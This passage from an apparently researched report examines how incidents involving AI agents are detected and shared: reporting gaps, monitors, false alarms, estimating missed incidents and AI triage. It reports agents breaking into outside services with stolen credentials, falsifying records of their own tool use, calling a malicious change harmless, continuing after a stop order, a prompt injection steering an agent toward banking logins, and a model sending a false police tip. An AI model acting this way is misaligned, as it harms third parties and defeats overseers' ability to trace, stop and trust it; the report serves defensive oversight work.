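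The provider may also have nothing unusual to detect. In July the agents took over an application belonging to a Modal customer, and Modal says that its own platform and the isolation between customers held. To Modal, this may have looked like a customer's program making many requests. The agents also used an account at a storage service that OpenAI does not name, along with several public web tools. Small companies of this kind could use a warning that gave an address and a time, but they are unlikely to search for AI agents themselves.

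National reporting rules leave geographical gaps. None of the European or American laws guarantees a warning to a clinic in Kenya or a ministry in Peru. If the operator is also in a country without reporting rules, neither the operator nor the victim has a duty to report the incident. The channel between Washington and Beijing covers the two countries with the leading developers, but the victims could be in any country.

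The Loss of Control Observatory's known search terms are in English. If the rest are too, it will miss most complaints in other languages. Low counts from a country could then reflect how few people there post in English on X more than how agents behave there.

### Valid accounts, unauthorised actions

An agent using a legitimate account may pass every observation point without raising an alarm. The keys that OpenAI's agents used in May were valid, so Hugging Face's systems would have recorded an ordinary user creating a repository. Inside OpenAI, many research runs shared one credential for the package server, so a log entry showing that credential could not, by itself, identify the agent responsible. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new runs on 5 and 6 July.

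Srikumar and Nguyen describe a 2025 case in which instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to the user's banking site to extract login details. The bank would have seen a visit from its customer's own browser. The agent's operator or the user could have compared that visit with the agent's task, but the bank had no record of the task.

This gap is likely to grow as people give agents more access. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, Tondapu describes how permissions can accumulate, as when an assistant starts by reading a calendar, then gets permission to move appointments, send email and use payment details. Each permission may be sensible when the user grants it, but together they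 let the agent do far more than any one task requires, and the account records will show all of it as permitted.

Giving each agent its own account would help the target distinguish the agent from its user. Determining whether a particular action was authorised would still require the operator's record of the task.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Most schemes assume that somebody can see enough of an incident to recognise it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain why this becomes harder as agents from different organisations interact. They wrote the study for the Australian government, which published it a month before OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. It describes three settings, according to the minimum governance that the agents have in common:

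- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer uses several agents to process claims.
- Under federated governance, several organisations' agents share a platform or marketplace with agreed rules.
- In open environments, agents operate on public infrastructure and no central authority governs them all.

An organisation in the first setting can stop the whole system by itself. In a shared marketplace, it needs the other members to enforce the rules. On the open internet, it may have no agreement with the people its agents affect, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

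OpenAI planned its July tests for the first setting, but within days its agents were operating in the third. The study deals mainly with agents meeting other agents, whereas Hugging Face and Medicare ran ordinary services that an agent entered. Its point about the limits of one organisation's control still applies. On 13 July, Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems but could not end the runs at OpenAI, which continued for another six days.

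The evidence was just as scattered. OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning, the Modal customer's application had commands, the storage account had stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had records of the damage. Hugging Face had to combine its own logs with logs from the outside sandbox to reconstruct the attack.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a shared format for agents' records, covering which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, so that investigators wouldn't have to translate between several kinds of log. Investigators would also need a way to tell which entries belong together, such as a run number that the agent's software attaches to every outside request. A run number would work well for an agent that overstepped its limits while doing its task, but would be less reliable for one that hid its activity, since agents in the July tests falsified records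 of their own tool use.

Confirming that an agent has stopped also requires records from every organisation involved. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system. The system's main screen acknowledges an order to stop, but a second agent, working for the first, continues to redirect shipments through another service. The article recommends independent records to confirm that a stop has taken effect everywhere.

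Something similar can happen within one company. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. They later found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A copy with little traffic outside the company could be much harder to find.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Organisers can count the cases a network finds, but its coverage also depends on the cases it misses. One way to estimate those is to plant test cases throughout the network without telling the reviewers, then count how many are caught. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something similar when they test their own monitors with synthetic attacks.

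If a network planted 200 test cases and acted on 120, its estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error from chance alone of about seven percentage points either way. The choice of cases could introduce a larger error. The estimate assumes that planted cases are as hard to detect as real ones and are spread across systems in the same proportions. If the network planted all 200 in its best-monitored systems, the result would not measure detection in the others.

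OpenAI is also adding decoys and automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work, but it announced them in August without any results. The July transcripts would now be a poor test of some of its monitors, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of the same behaviour.

Planted cases could also test whether findings reach the people who need them. A developer, a cloud provider and a hospital supplier could agree to let a harmless agent leave suspicious traces in the supplier's systems. A few managers would know about the drill, while other staff would respond as usual. The organisers could then measure how long a warning took to reach someone able to stop the agent. Such a drill in June might have revealed that OpenAI's responders and senior leaders were not sharing what they knew. Only organisations that consent can take part, and they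 are probably better prepared than those that refuse.

Another method estimates the total number of incidents using the overlap between two sources' lists. It multiplies the number of incidents on the first list by the number on the second, then divides by the number on both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

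Suppose developers find 60 incidents, outside researchers find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. Together, the two groups found 88 different incidents, or 44% of the estimated total.

This calculation requires that:

- the developers' chance of finding an incident does not depend on whether outsiders found it
- both groups look for the same kind of incident over the same period
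- every incident has some chance of appearing on either list, and some incidents are not much easier for both groups to find than others
- somebody can correctly match the two groups' descriptions of an incident and remove false alarms

If outsiders mostly follow up on incidents that developers have disclosed, the two lists will overlap too much. With 24 shared incidents instead of 12, the estimate falls to 100, and the groups appear to have found 76% of the total. The volunteers' searches for agent posts would have this problem. If 15 of the 18 sites that one searcher counted were also among another group's 23, the formula would give a total of about 28, only two more than the 26 they had found. The estimate would be that low mostly because both had started with the German wiki.

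Lists with different inclusion rules produce the opposite error. The Loss of Control Observatory's list and METR's would have little overlap even if both were complete, because only METR includes developers' tests. The formula would then greatly overestimate the number of missing incidents. Estimates based on small overlaps are also unstable, since halving the 12 shared incidents to six would double the estimate from 200 to 400. With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence, but the lists must still describe incidents consistently enough for statisticians to match them.

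A smaller and more practical test is possible with the July break-in. Investigators could check how many of the 510 files that the threat-intelligence team retrieved correspond to actions in Hugging Face's timeline. If 480 did, the timeline would cover about 94% of that sample. The result would apply only to less than nine hours of activity through those two repositories, but it would be a rare measurement of one organisation's records against another's.

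Neither method can measure activity that no observation point could have recorded. In the illustration, 300 of the 1,000 cases bypass all three monitors. Test cases planted only in places the monitors cover would give a detection rate of 79%, while the true rate would be 55%. The overlap method would also give 79%, because it would estimate a total of 700 cases.

A network would therefore have to estimate the unmonitored share separately. Developers could publish how many agent runs they host and how many they monitor. For open-weight models, the closest public figure is usually the download count, which does not show how many copies are running or what they are doing.

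## False alarms and alert fatigue

Monitoring more agents would find more incidents but also raise more false alarms, and somebody has to check each one. Precision, the share of alerts that are real cases, can be very low even when a monitor rarely makes mistakes, because unauthorised activity is rare. Low precision leads to alert fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention because most alerts prove harmless.

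### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Suppose a network monitors 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of which involve unauthorised activity, using a monitor that reads the transcripts and has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor catches nine of the 10 real cases and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so its precision is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. At 15 minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 30 people.

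Better detection would barely improve precision, which would still be only 1% if the monitor caught all 10 cases. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000.

Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. If a medical test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produced 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If the system detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would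 lower that share only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to 2%. Axelsson wrote that people would then stop caring when the alarm went off.

A monitor's usefulness depends on how common real cases are where it is used. In the British institute's tests, where 10 of 122 runs were real cases, the illustrative monitor would catch nine and probably raise no false alarms. In Anthropic's first search, where six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins, it would catch five or six and raise about 141 false alarms.

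A network can therefore improve precision by focusing on risky sessions. Suppose 10,000 of the million daily sessions are hacking tests, and half of the 10 real cases occur in them. Monitoring only those tests would produce four or five real alerts and 10 false ones, which reviewers could check in under four hours. But the network would miss every case outside the tests, including any like the Medicare breach.

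### Requiring two signals

Requiring evidence from two observation points can also reduce false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider also monitors the agents' network traffic, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitoring network could send reviewers only the sessions that both monitors flag, or every session that either one flags.

| Illustrative rule | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
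|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| Both monitors, with independent errors | 7.2 | 10 | 42% | 4 hours |
| Both monitors, when the traffic monitor repeats half of the transcript monitor's false alarms | 7.2 | 500 | 1.4% | 127 hours |
| Either monitor, with independent errors | 9.8 | 10,990 | 0.09% | 2,750 hours |

Requiring both signals reduces false alerts from 1,000 to 10 but lowers the detection rate from 90% to 72%. This is a good trade if the network has only a few reviewers, because they could not have examined 1,009 alerts properly.

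Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alert removes fewer false alarms when both tend to flag the same harmless sessions. Both might flag an agent that downloads a large software update from an unfamiliar server, for example, because the transcript and the traffic both look odd. If the traffic monitor flags half of the roughly 1,000 harmless sessions that the transcript monitor has flagged, about 500 false alerts remain. Before relying on two signals, operators should therefore check how often both are wrong about the same sessions, because this can't be calculated from their separate false-alarm rates.

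Accepting an alert from either monitor catches more cases but also produces more false alarms, because each extra observation point adds its own. Here, finding less than one extra case a day would require about 2,500 more hours of review.

### Evidence from security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms such teams could tolerate. He relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Security analysts have since had to work with a much higher share of false alarms than that.

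For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Some worked at large organisations that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If those analysts divided the alerts equally and read them all in an eight-hour day, they would have less than six seconds for each.

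The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Survey respondents differed on how many of the alerts they investigated were real threats. One said 1 in 100, and another said 50 in 200.

Interviewees also distinguished actual false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers". These are alerts where the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to allow, such as an outdated version of Java that it still needs. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem, which may be because people don't call an alert false when they think the tool is working as designed.

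Many alerts about AI agents are likely to be benign triggers, where the monitor correctly reports an action that turns out to be authorised. For example, a monitor may report that an agent opened an account on an outside website when the operator had asked it to. Making the monitor more accurate would not prevent this alert.

Experiments suggest that people become worse at recognising attacks when they rarely see one. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, describe an earlier study in which people judged simulated alarms. Some had trained on a set in which 52% of the alarms were real, and others on a set in which 12% were. Everyone then judged a set in which 32% were real. Those who had trained with more real attacks caught more of them and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks. In another study that Layman and Roden cite,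 people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these emails became rarer.

Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) take a more optimistic view in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*. They suggest, based partly on personal experience, that analysts become comfortable with frequent false alarms, which teach them what normal activity looks like. This is plausible for an analyst who watches one familiar network, but less so for someone who reviews agents from many organisations, where normal activity varies.

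*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 analysts at a European security operations centre on six cases drawn from the centre's own alerts. They had 30 minutes to decide which were real threats and explain why. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but explained only 22 of those 60 correctly. On the two real threats, they were right 19 times out of 24, wrongly dismissed the alert four times and gave no answer once. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. Several analysts complained of missing information, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's list of its own equipment.

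Six cases at one centre cannot establish a general error rate, and the analysts knew they were taking part in a study. But the weak explanations would be a particular problem for a network, because if one member tells another only that an alert was false, the recipient cannot know whether the same reason applies to its own alert.

### False alarms that sharing creates

Sharing a false alarm multiplies the time it wastes. If a network mistakenly warns 120 members, about as many as the alliance behind SAFE had in August, and each spends two hours searching its logs, they lose 240 hours in total. That is almost as much as a full day's review in the first illustration.

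Several organisations can also report the same incident. Hugging Face, Modal, OpenAI and the researchers who found the stolen files could each have reported the July break-in, with different start times and different names for the same servers. If analysts counted these reports as four incidents, they would think the problem was four times as common as it is. But if they merged reports too readily, they might miss a separate attack on the same day. Analysts could link related reports under a shared incident number and keep the originals, so that they can separate them if the match is wrong.

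Repeated rumours are hard to recognise because extra reports seem to confirm the first. If analysts initially give a suspected incident a 1% chance of being real, and a report is 10 times as likely if the incident is real as if it is not, three independent reports would raise the chance to 91%. If two of the senders were only repeating what the third had told them, the chance would be 9%. Axios' figure of tens of thousands of incidents spread in this way. Anyone reporting to a network should therefore say whether they saw the activity in their own records or heard about it from someone else.

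Authorised tests cause false alarms even within a single organisation. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team had once seen a huge amount of unusual network traffic that the networking team, sitting at the next desks, knew nothing about. It came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned. Such confusion is more likely between organisations. A cloud provider that sees an agent attacking a server may not know that the server's owner hired a company to test it.

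A central team would also lack local knowledge. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) point out in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that companies that monitor alerts for other businesses keep switching between customers and can see little of how each one works. Analysts at such companies told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forwarded many doubtful alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Strict reporting deadlines could also lead a network's members to report doubtful alarms.

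People may also send false reports deliberately, to harm a competitor, get an innocent company's addresses blocked or distract investigators from a real attack. AI models can invent reports too, as Anthropic's model did when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt has opened a hotline for AI agents to contact him. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight*, the hotline does not require senders to prove who they are. That makes sense for an agent that has no account of its own, but it also lets a person pose as an agent.

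Analysts can test a suspicious report by asking for a detail that another organisation can check, such as the time and address of a connection. A forger can write a convincing transcript but will find it much harder to create a matching entry in a cloud provider's logs.

### Registers, grades and feedback

A register of authorised tests would let analysts quickly check whether someone had approved the activity they were seeing. Each entry could give the testing organisation, the permitted targets, the addresses the test will use, its start and end times, and a phone number that someone always answers. To keep tests confidential, the register could let analysts look up particular addresses without publishing the full list.

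Moosmann and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. The only one of their six cases that all 12 analysts judged correctly was a scheduled security scan. Eight analysts also explained it correctly, using the scanner's identifier and the centre's equipment records. Moosmann and colleagues also cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, for the claim that benign triggers cause most alarms. If that holds for AI agents, a register could remove many false alerts.

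But a register would be dangerous if analysts used it to close alerts automatically, because the agents in the Hugging Face, Anthropic and British cases were all taking authorised tests. A listing should clear only activity that stays within the listed targets and times. If an agent goes beyond them, analysts can use the listing to find someone to call.

Graded alerts would help a network use weak evidence without sending all of it to people. In the illustration with two independent monitors, the roughly 17 sessions a day that trigger both could go straight to a reviewer. About 992 more trigger only the transcript monitor, and about two of those are real. The network could keep these as low-grade alerts for computers to search, and raise the grade if another member reports the same address or account. This would give it a chance of recovering the two real cases, which a rule requiring both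 signals would discard.

The grade should reflect how strong the evidence is and leave severity to a separate field, unlike the Loss of Control Observatory's single score.

Members that send alerts need to know whether each one proved real, benign or impossible to resolve, and why, so that they can fix the causes of false alarms. Some monitoring companies already review past alerts with their customers and adjust their rules. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should study false positives as closely as real detections. This would be especially useful if a few badly written rules caused most of the false alarms, because rewriting them would save far more time than reviewing their alerts faster. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism of machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, which accept large numbers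 of alerts and then try to sort them. The paper focuses instead on making detection rules more specific.

Some noisy rules are too important to remove. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a monitoring company whose customer apparently sold folding tables. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The company could not turn the rule off without missing real attacks. A narrow exception for the customer's product pages might have worked, but an attacker who learned of it could try to use it to avoid detection.

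### When AI sorts the alerts

In AI triage, a model screens alerts and passes only some of them to human reviewers. Hugging Face's AI system for sorting security records helped the company find the July intrusion. Suppose a triage model receives the transcript monitor's 1,009 daily alerts and discards 95% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. Reviewers would receive about 50 false alerts and eight real ones, which they could check in 15 hours instead of 250. The overall detection rate would fall from 90% to 81%.

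The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows the kinds of mistakes a triage model can make. Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the message board and transcripts for passages that people should read. This was more open-ended than sorting alerts, but both tasks require selecting a little from far more than people could examine. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. MINT Research's summary of the investigation adds that the agents expressed too much confidence.

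Some of the errors also favoured the agents under investigation, as Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as harmless. Sol did not clearly identify this as malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the original analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A triage model with this tendency might dismiss an alert whenever the agent had written a plausible explanation for its actions.

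Asking the same model for a second opinion therefore gives little protection, which supports the US agencies' advice to use a different family of models for cross-checks. Agents running on the same model as Sol had also taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. The researchers found no specific case of it lying in its analysis.

The investigators still consider the AI tools worth using, although they believe a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. People could not have examined so much material in the time available, and better instructions improved the tools' results somewhat.

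The safest way for a network to use AI triage is to let it decide the order in which people read alerts. If there are too many to read, the model in effect discards the ones it ranks lowest, so somebody needs to check those. Random checks take a lot of time when real cases are so rare. In the illustration, the model discards about 950 false alerts and one real one each day. Rereading 100 of them a day would take 25 hours of work and find a real case about once every 11 days. Planting realistic cases would reveal the model's error rate much sooner and give human reviewers more practice at recognising unauthorised activity.

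### A false warning or a missed incident

How much evidence a network should require before issuing a warning depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed incident would cause. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for ordinary security alerts, where acting on every signal wastes resources because most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting can bring more evidence, but it also gives a real intruder more time to act.

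A warning is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the incident is real, *L* is the loss that a warning would prevent, and *C* is the loss that a false warning would cause. This means that *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a warning about a real incident would save 1,000 hours of repair work. If a mistaken private notice wastes 10 hours of the recipient's time, a private notice is worth sending when the chance of a real incident is above about 1%. If a mistaken public warning that names a company wastes 1,000 hours, the chance should be above 50%. These figures are invented, but they show why a network needs different standards for private notices and public warnings. In the earlier illustration, an alert from the transcript monitor alone has a 0.9% chance of being real, just below the standard for a private notice. An alert that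 both monitors raise independently has a 42% chance, which is well above the standard for a private notice but below the standard for a public warning.

The harm from missed incidents is fairly well documented. In 2013, a new detection tool at the US retailer Target flagged malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function, as many centres do for fear that a false alarm would interrupt the business.

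There is less evidence about false public warnings of AI incidents. When the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare breach, he also mentioned three other sites that agents may have visited. This seems to have done little harm, probably because he described the visits only as possible and the government said they appeared normal. Wrongly naming a company as the source of an attack could drive away its customers, and if the company is a foreign developer, the mistake could start a diplomatic dispute. A network can reduce these risks by publishing the suspicious address and behaviour but withholding the operator's name until it has confirmed the attribution.

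The formula also treats each warning separately, although a false one makes people less likely to act on the next. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to try to get past an alarm while a building is in normal use, because guards who are used to false alarms at those hours will respond less carefully. A network that issued public warnings whenever the chance of a real incident was just above 50% would be wrong almost half the time, and its members might soon stop searching their logs. The standard for public warnings should therefore be higher than the formula suggests.
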